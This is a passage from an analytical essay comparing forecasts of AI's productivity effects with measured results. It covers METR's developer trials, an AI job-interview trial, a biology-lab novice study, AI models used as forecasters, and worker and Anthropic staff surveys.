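with a minimum of zero. A guess of 1.63x therefore still earned about $19. The minimum makes the formula slightly flawed, as the paper acknowledges, because someone whose guess is off by more than 1 loses nothing further by being even more wrong. An expert who thought such large errors likely could gain by giving something other than an honest best guess. For everyone else the incentive was sound, and it is hard to see how it would have pushed the average so far upwards.

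A likelier reason is that the experts relied on earlier trials, in which programmers completed set exercises. Those trials had reported gains of 21% and 56%, and the experts' averages fall between the two. The 56% gain came from building a very basic web server. AI does best on self-contained jobs like this, and similar programs are common in the text models learn from.

The developers' estimates after the trial are harder to excuse. By then they had spent weeks working with and without AI, yet their estimate of the speed-up fell only from 24% to 20%. The first figure adds up forecasts in minutes for every task, while the second averages one overall multiplier from each developer, but neither question should have produced a large gain where the trial found a loss. Doing the work does little to help people judge the effect, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. The technical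 workers who told METR in 2026 how much AI had raised their value faced the same difficulty.

### The developers' ranking of tasks

The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. By itself, this ability has little to do with AI, because people who know a project can tell which bugs are small and which are large.

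Although the developers were wrong about the size of the gain, they were roughly right about which tasks would benefit more than others. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by how much time the developers expected to save. AI did not slow them down in the top group, where they expected to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

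Their forecasts for the top group were still far too high. Saving a third of the time means working 1.5 times as fast, so if AI made no difference on those tasks, the developers overestimated the speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 there too. The groups were small, and the paper warns against relying on any single comparison of this kind. Still, the pattern suggests that a manager could trust a worker's ranking of tasks by expected benefit when deciding where to try AI first, but measure the actual saving before promising an earlier delivery date.

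### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using screen recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between subsets of tasks. They found evidence for five and evidence against six. For the other ten, the evidence was mixed, unclear or missing.

Some of the five factors concern how well the developers knew their work. AI slowed them down more on the types of task they rated themselves expert at, and less where they expected to need documentation. One developer who had never worked with a feature called Git hooks thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, did not see how an AI agent could do better there. Experts in old projects also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. One developer complained that the model lacked the context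 for why a particular line had to stay to support older software, and that this was very hard to explain to it.

The size and complexity of the projects added to the slowdown. Developers described the AI making odd changes in unrelated parts of the code, which they had to find and remove. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and every developer reported having to modify AI-written code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing away the result and doing it by hand.

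In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting for it about 4%. A 19% slowdown means that 16% of the time spent with AI was extra. Those two activities total 13%, too little to explain the slowdown even before subtracting the time AI saved on coding, so prompting and idle time must have contributed too. The breakdown is only a rough guide to the whole trial, because the people labelling the recordings started with the shorter ones. Newman reports that it omits many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns.

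The remaining explanation is over-optimism. Developers could stop using AI whenever they liked, so being allowed to use it would not have slowed them down if they had known exactly when it helped. The slowdown suggests that they kept using it where it did not help, as one would expect of people who thought it was saving them a fifth of their time. If so, their mistaken forecast helped cause the slowdown.

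Some of the developers may have accepted a loss of speed because the work felt easier. One said that tasks took less effort with AI, though another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Using AI would not be a mistake for people who knowingly traded speed for comfort, but these developers believed that it was making them faster.

Four of the 16 developers were faster with AI. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) relays the account of one of them, Quentin Anthony, whose tasks took 38% less time. This matched the machine-learning experts' average prediction, although an estimate for one person rests on few tasks. Anthony thought developers call language models tools but "treat them more like a magic bullet", and keep trying because the model always seems close to a solution. Anthony did not think the others lacked skill.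 Models also become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Anthony recommended starting new conversations often, choosing a model for its strengths (the models were good at writing tests, for instance, but poor at low-level programming for graphics chips), and setting a firm limit on the time spent with it.

### Objections to the trial

The sample of sixteen developers was small, but each worked both with and without AI, so the comparison does not depend on two groups being equally skilled. The researchers also recalculated the interval in ways that allow for similarities among one person's tasks. Most gave similar results, and one gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval began at a slowdown of only 2%, so a wider one could easily include no effect. The small sample matters more when judging which other developers the result applies to. Developers who relied heavily on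 AI may have chosen not to take part, since they would have had to give it up on about half their tasks.

The most common complaint was that the developers had too little practice with AI tools. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but fewer than half had used Cursor. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, who posts on Hacker News as narush, answered that some earlier trials had found gains among people with no more experience, so a steep learning curve could not explain why this trial came out differently. He added that most of the developers were used to writing prompts, which people had considered the main skill before the result was known. A commenter replied that being able to write prompts doesn't make someone good with these tools, just as being able to cut onions doesn't make someone a good cook. Practice may also affect the comparison because developers who have used AI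 for years may have become worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if the tools had not improved.

The trial included too few experienced Cursor users to show what several hundred hours of practice would do. The slowdown did not shrink over roughly the first 50 hours of use, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The one developer known at first to have more than 50 hours' experience was about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to support the critics. After the paper appeared online, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours of experience all along. AI had slowed that developer down, and including both developers brings the estimated effect for experienced users to roughly zero.

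Newman's main reservation is that the trial tested AI in about the hardest setting for it, on large, old projects with strict standards and with developers who knew them thoroughly. Becker and colleagues agree, and say that their results are compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code and don't show that AI slows down most programmers. This is a good reason not to generalise from the slowdown, but it does much less to excuse the inaccurate forecasts, because the experts had read a description of these projects and the developers had worked on them for years.

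Developers may also have done more thorough work with AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, which could mean extra features or more careful testing. The authors told Newman privately that they gave this little weight. The number of lines varies enormously between tasks, sometimes because a program generates whole files automatically, and the difference was not statistically significant. They had also checked many measures, so one was likely to stand out by chance. When they read the code, they saw at most a slight tendency towards more tests and comments. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

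METR could not rule out every other explanation for the slowdown. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they may have done the tasks without AI when they were fresher. Narush conceded that there was no evidence either way. Developers were also paid by the hour, which gave them no reason to hurry, but METR feared that a bonus for each finished task would encourage them to split tasks up or lower their standards. Forbidden AI use and unfinished tasks are easier to dismiss as explanations. The researchers saw AI used in only three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and the slowdown was 21% among developers who had finished everything assigned to them.

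### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then many developers had moved from editors like Cursor to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. The new trial covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the original 16. The other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, some of them newer and smaller.

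| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84x |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), who published these figures in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called them an unreliable signal and said the true gain was probably larger.

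The main reason is the selection effect caused by refusals and withheld tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and halves the time for the other four, cutting the total from ten hours to eight, or 20%. If the developer doesn't want to do those four without AI and keeps them out of the trial, the researchers see only the other six and measure no saving. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

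METR (2026) quotes a developer who avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Someone else said working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. When developers declined to join the trial, all their tasks were missing from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so working without AI now took more patience and paid less.

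Some developers were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest without AI, the completed tasks understated how long work takes without AI and made AI look less useful.

For other problems, the direction of the bias is harder to determine. Developers often did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken them. Some finished the same task to a different standard depending on whether they had AI. Some also chose different kinds of work to suit the agents (task substitution).

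METR thinks the missing people and tasks were a minority, which limits the bias. It concludes, partly from conversations with participants, that developers were likely getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's published data to see how much the missing work might matter. AI reduced working time by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. AI again helped more where developers had forecast larger savings, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it showed a bigger difference.

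TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and that AI's effect on it would have been near the top of what the sample showed. This raised the time saving to about 20%, or a multiplier of 1.25x. TFD offers this figure as an illustration, not a best guess. The figure depends on the missing tasks resembling ones that developers were willing to submit. A task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without has a multiplier of 10x, and if many such tasks were missing, 1.25x would be much too low.

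Giving all developers the same task would prevent them from withholding tasks they dread. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that did this to compare a newer model with an older one, and found a speed-up of 1.8x. AI enthusiasts also had less reason to refuse to take part, because no condition ruled out AI.

### Using the 2025 result now

The early-2025 trial shows that well-informed people can all overestimate how much AI will speed up work. Economists and machine-learning experts gave almost identical forecasts, which might have looked like independent confirmation. The developers, who knew the most about the work, came closer, but their forecasts were still too high by a factor of 1.6. But all 104 people were forecasting the same experiment, so their errors count as one large miss and don't show how often such misses happen.

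The trial is very weak evidence about today's tools. METR estimated at the time that the models tested could complete tasks that take a person one or two hours, and by November 2026 the newest models could complete tasks that take about a working week. Most developers in the trial also worked alongside the AI on one task at a time, while agents now do much of the work unsupervised. METR itself considered the 19% slowdown out of date by February 2026, so it is a poor estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed late that year.

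It is just as risky to assume that later forecasts will be wrong by the same amount. Suppose someone in late 2025 had divided the developers' original forecast of 1.32x by 1.57, the unrounded error from the first trial. The corrected forecast would have been 0.84x. The returning developers' measured multiplier was 1.22x, so this would have been too low by a factor of 1.45, and by more if the missing tasks would have shown a larger gain. The uncorrected forecast would have been only 8% too high.

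## Other experiments whose results were predicted in advance

To tell whether the developer trial was typical, we need other experiments that randomly assigned access to AI and for which someone recorded a prediction of the result. Such experiments are rare. Two others have well-documented forecasts, one about job interviews and one about laboratory work, and the forecasts erred in opposite directions.

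### Job interviews run by an AI voice agent

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025. Of these, 67,056 were eligible for an interview. Eligible applicants were randomly assigned to an AI voice agent (40,103), a human recruiter (13,557), or a choice between the two (13,396, of whom 78% chose the AI).

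The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and reasoning test. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to offer a job, so the trial measures the effect of automating only the interview.

| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
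|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% more |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% more |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% more |

The company asked its recruiters to predict these results, and 173 answered. They said only whether the figures for AI-interviewed applicants would be lower, equal or higher.

| Prediction | Lower | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
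| Offer rate | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Retention rate | 48% | 39% | 13% |

Jabarian and Henkel describe their findings as contrary to the recruiters' forecasts. Pessimists did outnumber optimists by more than two to one on offers and more than three to one on retention, but the median answer to both questions was "equal". That forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.12 on offers and 1.17 on retention. The 12% rise in offers was just one more offer per hundred applicants, which some people might reasonably call equal.

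Whether the recruiters were wrong about retention depends on how they understood the question. The 17% gain counts everyone who applied. Of the people who started work, 82% were still there a month later, whichever way the company had interviewed them. The AI group had more employees still there after a month because more of its applicants got offers and more of those who accepted turned up. A recruiter who took "retention rate" to mean the share of new starters who stay was right to answer "equal".

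The recruiters were more clearly wrong about interview quality, which 61% expected to be lower with AI. The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for humans. Recruiters also gave higher scores to applicants the AI had interviewed than to those they had interviewed themselves, mostly because they gave fewer low scores. The AI got these results even though 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant would not talk to an AI, and another 7% failed for technical reasons.

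These predictions are borderline as advance forecasts because the company surveyed the recruiters after the experiment had ended. The recruiters had presumably not seen the results, but 98 of them had evaluated applicants in the trial and could have noticed a pattern. They had also made most of the hiring decisions they were predicting. They seem to have learned little from taking part, like the developers who still believed AI had sped them up after they finished the work. The recruiters were also judging a system that could take over part of their job, which may have made them less willing to expect good results from it.

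Later versions of the study support the findings. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the evidence comes from one company, one country's labour market and one kind of job.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

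In mid-2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks.

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict that share for each group. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median answers. The last two columns below show the predicted success rate with AI divided by the predicted rate without it, and how that ratio compares with the measured one.

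| Forecasters | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Ratio too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Measured | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | |

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates and the virologists were furthest off, with the biosecurity experts in between. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may have helped more than knowledge of the subject, though they warn that the groups were small. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate what beginners could do in a laboratory, with or without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, which was closer to the actual result than the doubling the superforecasters expected. In percentage points, the superforecasters were slightly closer, expecting a gain of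 8 points while the virologists expected 10.

The measured ratio is based on only nine successes, five without AI (6.6%) and four with it (5.2%), in groups of about 76 people. One more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal, so the trial doesn't show that AI did any harm. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, although the overall advantage was not statistically significant.

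Chance is unlikely to explain the forecasts' error, though. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, four or fewer successes would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

Part of the error probably arose because it is hard to predict success at several tasks in a row. Suppose the three tasks were equally hard and success at one had no bearing on the others. A 27% chance of completing all three would then correspond to a 65% chance at each, because 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 is about 0.27. The measured 5.2% would correspond to 37%. Forecasters who were too high by a factor of 1.7 on each task would therefore be too high by a factor of five on the whole set. Someone who is good at one task is probably good at the others, which would weaken this effect but not remove it.

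Forecasters may also have relied too heavily on benchmarks. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Answering an expert's question is different from helping a beginner who may not know what to ask. For example, about 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped the AI work out what had gone wrong with an experiment.

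After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. Models were changing quickly, with four new frontier models released during the trial, so this range is narrow. The forecasters had overestimated AI the first time and may now have overcorrected.

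### Trials without a usable forecast

Many other experiments have produced surprising results, but usually nobody had recorded a forecast that could be scored. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser and found no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while the others lost about 8%. Earlier experiments had found average gains of up to 0.40 standard deviations, with the biggest benefits going to weaker performers. Anyone who extended those findings to Kenya would have been wrong about both the average and who benefited, but this doesn't count as a failed forecast because nobody wrote the prediction down beforehand.

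Estimates made afterwards don't count as advance predictions either. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* reports that programmers who built a web server 56% faster with GitHub's Copilot estimated their gain at about 35%, so people can underestimate AI's help as well as overestimate it. The same review reports that Microsoft advertised a saving of five minutes per patient visit from an AI note-taking tool, while a matched comparison of clinicians found a saving of about 46 seconds. Microsoft's figure was an average among existing users, not a prediction for any particular hospital.

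Prediction platforms could fill this gap. *AI sycophancy and decision-making* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used the Social Science Prediction Platform in April 2026 to collect forecasts of whether AI use polarises people's decisions. A lottery made 2% of respondents eligible for a fixed payment if their forecast fell within set bounds. This rewards people for naming the result they think most likely, which can differ from their average expectation when they think a very large effect is possible. The study was about decisions in general, so it does not add to the number of experiments on work whose results were predicted in advance.

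### AI models as forecasters

Researchers can also ask AI models for forecasts, as Vivalt did in a November 2026 paper. The 1,459 usable questions came from 36 economics papers, several of them about AI. One of these, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), found that an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Others tested AI help with patent drafting, and some of the 36, such as a study of school phone bans, did not involve AI. Vivalt's averages pool all the papers, so they don't show how well the models predict trials of AI in particular.

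The models predicted the size of every effect without access to the web. Vivalt scored each model only on papers first released after its training data ended. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers. The table compares Astra's mean squared error, in squared standard deviations, with that of two simple rules, and lower is better.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
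| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was only 0.053 standard deviations, but most of the effects were small too. The square roots of the figures in the table give a typical error of about 0.15 standard deviations and a typical effect of about 0.20, so the typical error was roughly three-quarters as large as the typical effect. Some of that error is random noise in the trials' own results, which no forecaster could predict. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, the ratio falls to about three-fifths.

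The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were good. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, they did so 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, whereas DellaVigna and Vivalt had found that more confident human forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. Like human forecasters, the models tended to overestimate effects, but only slightly. For the three newest models, each additional unit of forecast effect corresponded to an additional 0.86 to 0.90 units of actual effect.

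No people answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether AI models forecast experiments better than experts do. Vivalt made a rougher comparison with 635 older evaluations of development programmes. Predicting each evaluation's result from others of the same kind gave a median error of 0.093 standard deviations. Once Vivalt rescaled the older effects to match the size of the new ones, GPT-6 Astra's advantage in mean squared error could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

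The sample also favours studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to predict. Leaked results are a smaller worry, because the models still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had predicted best.

### What separates the overestimates from the underestimates

The table puts the laboratory and interview trials beside the developer trial by Becker and colleagues.

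| Experiment | Forecasters | Predicted effect of AI | Measured effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers | 104 developers and experts | 1.3x to 1.6x speed | 0.84x | Too high by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 |
| Laboratory novices | 77 superforecasters and experts | 2.3x success rate | 0.79x | Too high by a factor of 2.9 |
| AI interviewer, job offers | 173 recruiters | No change | 1.12x | Too low by a factor of 1.1 |
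| AI interviewer, retention | 173 recruiters | No change | 1.17x per applicant, no change per starter | Too low by a factor of 1.2, or correct |

Forecasters overestimated the benefit both for developers who had spent years on their projects and for people new to a laboratory, so the user's experience doesn't explain the direction of the error. Familiarity with the task doesn't explain it either, because the developers and the recruiters were both predicting the effect of AI on work they did every day, and they erred in opposite directions.

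The distinction between AI that assists a person and AI that replaces one fits the three cases better. The developers and the laboratory novices had to decide when to use AI, what to ask and which answers to trust, and a forecaster who thinks mainly about what the AI can do will tend to overlook how much can go wrong in those decisions. In the Kenyan trial, the weaker businesses received much the same advice as the stronger ones but were more likely to act on generic suggestions such as cutting prices. Doctors in a randomised trial of AI note-taking tools used them in only about a third of visits. The interviewing agent needed no such judgement from its users. It asked a fixed list of questions more consistently than busy recruiters did, an advantage that is easy to miss when imagining a conversation with a machine.

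The same three cases fit other explanations equally well. The recruiters were the only forecasters whose own task the AI was taking over, and the only ones who predicted a direction instead of a number. The interviews and the web server exercise, in which programmers underestimated their gain, were also short and standardised, while the laboratory work had many steps that could each go wrong. Separating these explanations would take trials that vary one feature at a time, such as one in which outsiders forecast the effect of an AI that replaces a worker.

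Three experiments are far too few to establish a general bias. At least two of the three errors had to be in the same direction, whether or not forecasters are biased. All three trials also tested AI systems from the first eight or nine months of 2025. DellaVigna and Vivalt's 66 completed projects are better evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects that experiments find, and most of that tendency may be unrelated to AI.

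Published errors are probably larger than is typical, because a forecast that was about right may appear only in an appendix or nowhere. Jabarian and Henkel reported in their 2025 abstract that the results contradicted the recruiters' forecasts, but they didn't mention the forecasts in the abstract of the 2026 revision, so a reader searching recent abstracts would miss the one case in which people expected too little. Having an AI model forecast the results of every registered trial of AI at work from the trial's plan would be a cheap partial remedy, because it would produce forecasts for the unsurprising trials too.

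## What workers say AI saves them and what measurements show

Few employers run a trial before deciding what to expect from AI. Most ask the people who use it, and most productivity forecasts start from their answers. These self-estimates are closer to forecasts than to measurements, because a worker who reports that AI halved the time for a job is guessing how long the job would have taken without it.

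### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It found most of them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its staff's contacts. The response rate was 2% among people it emailed and much higher among its staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. Respondents had been programming for an average of 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months.

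The median answer to a question about speed was 3x. Taken literally, this means that the work done in a 40-hour week would have taken 120 hours without AI. The medians for three questions about value were lower, from 1.4x to 2x. For these, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many people just like them but without AI the team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI.

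For one of the value questions, respondents also gave estimates for other years. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. By their own account, the multiplier had grown by 54% in a year, and they expected it to grow by 25% in the next. Another 54% rise would have brought it to 3.1x. METR wants to repeat the survey with the same people, and if it does so next year, the 2027 forecast could be checked against their new answers.

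The 1.3x figure for March 2025 is close to the gain that developers in METR's trial believed they were getting from AI that spring, when it was in fact slowing them down. The figure therefore plausibly reflects what people thought at the time, but its accuracy as a measure of AI's effect is doubtful.

METR looked for signs that the answers were too high and found that its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates. They may instead have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

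METR also reviewed the seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described AI doing things that didn't match METR's sense of what agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value. The other two gave too little information to judge. We can learn little about the typical answer from these seven extreme ones, and the median would stay the same if all seven fell to 3x.

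As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for a month, which at least suggests that respondents believed their answers. METR considers this weak evidence because employers receive most of the value of an employee's extra output, and because it had to rely on an AI model's estimates of what respondents earned.

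### Old tasks, new tasks and value

One would expect the gap between 3x and 1.4–2x if people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. Suppose an analyst writes ten reports in a 40-hour week, at four hours each. AI cuts each report to 3.6 hours, or 36 hours for all ten. The analyst spends the other four hours using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken two days without it. Nobody had asked for the dashboard before because it was worth only one day of work, the same as two reports.

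| What is compared | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: time for the ten reports, without and with AI | 40 ÷ 36 | 1.11x |
| Value: the week's output, in reports | 12 ÷ 10 | 1.2x |
| New tasks: time for the reports and dashboard, without and with AI | 56 ÷ 40 | 1.4x |

An analyst could truthfully say that this week's work would have taken 1.4 times as long without AI, even though AI made the week's work only 1.2 times as valuable to the employer.

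METR (2026) argues that this ordering holds generally, and Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the mathematics:

gain on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ ÷ Σ t₁x₀

gain on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ ÷ Σ t₁x₁

Here t₀ and t₁ are the hours each kind of task takes without and with AI, and x₀ and x₁ are how many of each kind the worker does before and after getting AI. The gain in value can't be lower than the gain on old tasks, because the worker could use AI to do more of the same work. It also can't be higher than the gain on new tasks. If it were, a scaled-down version of the new mix of tasks would have been worth more than the old mix even without AI, and the worker would already have been doing it.

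The proof assumes that 10% more of everything is worth 10% more, and that workers know how AI affects their work when they choose tasks. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know how AI affected their work, and METR accepts that mistaken beliefs could reverse the order.

The three measures differ more when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. In METR's example, an engineer divides an eight-hour day between documents and code changes, and the day's value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. If AI doubles the speed of code changes, the gains are 1.33x on old tasks, 1.41x in value and 1.5x on new tasks. If it increases that speed fivefold, the gains are 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x. Speed could therefore become a worse guide to value as AI becomes more capable.

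METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick. One *Formal Uplift* author began building personal apps with Claude Code once a new model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each would once have taken months, so the time saved felt enormous. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. For tasks like these, the speedup can exceed the gain in value by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that this partly explains why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity grows modestly.

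The same problem affects estimates that don't rely on workers' opinions. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used an AI model to judge from chat transcripts how long tasks would have taken without Claude. They found that Claude cut the time by 80%, a fivefold speedup, and that people regularly used it for tasks making up about 11% of work, weighted by wages. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives a productivity gain of around 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high. Someone whose job includes writing memos may now ask for quick memos that they would never have written before, and speeding those up fivefold doesn't show that Claude speeds up their usual memos as much.

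Survey answers also suggest that people are taking on new kinds of work. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of Claude users, people in the highest- and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest gains, which they most often attributed to doing new tasks. METR had expected an even bigger gap between speed and value in its own survey. If building a website would have taken 30 times as long without AI, it raises the speed multiplier to 3.9x even if it takes only a tenth of the week and the rest of the work is no faster. Respondents may have been thinking partly about speed when they answered the value questions. If so, even the 1.4x to 2x they reported for value is too high.

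### Surveys of hours saved, and timed work

Surveys of ordinary workers give much smaller figures. In a national survey of American workers in November 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that people who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working hours, a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4%.

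*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed well suited to AI, such as software development, teaching and journalism. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The study then linked the survey answers to official records and found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours.

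The workers' figure of 3% could still be right despite the official records. An employee who finishes a report an hour early usually fills the hour with other work, so their recorded hours stay the same. Their pay would rise only if the employer noticed the extra output and shared the benefit. The records are better evidence that little of the saving reached workers' pay than that there was no saving.

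Time savings of 3% and 5.4% equal speedups of only 1.03x and 1.06x, far below METR's 3x. Much of the gap comes from who was surveyed and when. The American and Danish workers were using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 for part of their work, while half of METR's respondents regularly used Claude Code in 2026. The questions also differed. People asked about hours saved are likely to start from their actual week, while people asked for a multiplier may think of the tasks where AI helped most.

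Few studies compare workers' self-reports with measurements of similar people. METR finds that surveys have generally reported larger gains than field experiments, but most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were better. The only field study METR knows of that asked participants to estimate the same quantity it measured is its own early-2025 trial, in which developers overestimated their gain. By contrast, programmers who built a web server with GitHub's Copilot underestimated theirs.

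METR's later trial allows a rougher comparison. The midpoint between the survey's medians for March 2025 and March 2026 is about 1.6x, which corresponds to a date soon after the trial began in August 2025. The timed results were 1.22x for returning developers and 1.04x for new ones, so the self-reports look too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Part of that gap must come from the tasks developers kept out of the trial, and part from comparing self-reported value with measured speed, so the true error could be smaller. METR also notes that some developers reported very large speed-ups, but it does not use those reports to correct its timings.

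*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), by Albert Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub, compared Copilot users' ratings of their own productivity with software logs of how they used the tool. How often users accepted suggestions predicted their ratings better than how much of the suggested code survived later editing, perhaps because accepting a suggestion is immediately pleasant and the work of replacing it can come much later.

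### Anthropic's staff surveys

AI companies also survey their own employees, who use the newest models before anyone else. In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (2x) and a mean of 152% (2.5x). If only one person answered 700%, leaving out that answer would lower the mean to about 115%. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users and produced higher figures, so Anthropic included people from general research and maintenance roles in this one.

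Anthropic asked the same 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. Two answered that it already could and three that it probably would. Anthropic contacted all five, partly because some had given answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them. Each either had a different or easier standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported the result as 0 out of 16. Its system card describes no similar conversations with the 11 who had answered no, so the follow-up could only lower the count.

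The model had passed most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on this survey of its staff to decide that the model could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was proceeding "on the basis of vibes". In April, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers too, but did not hold one.

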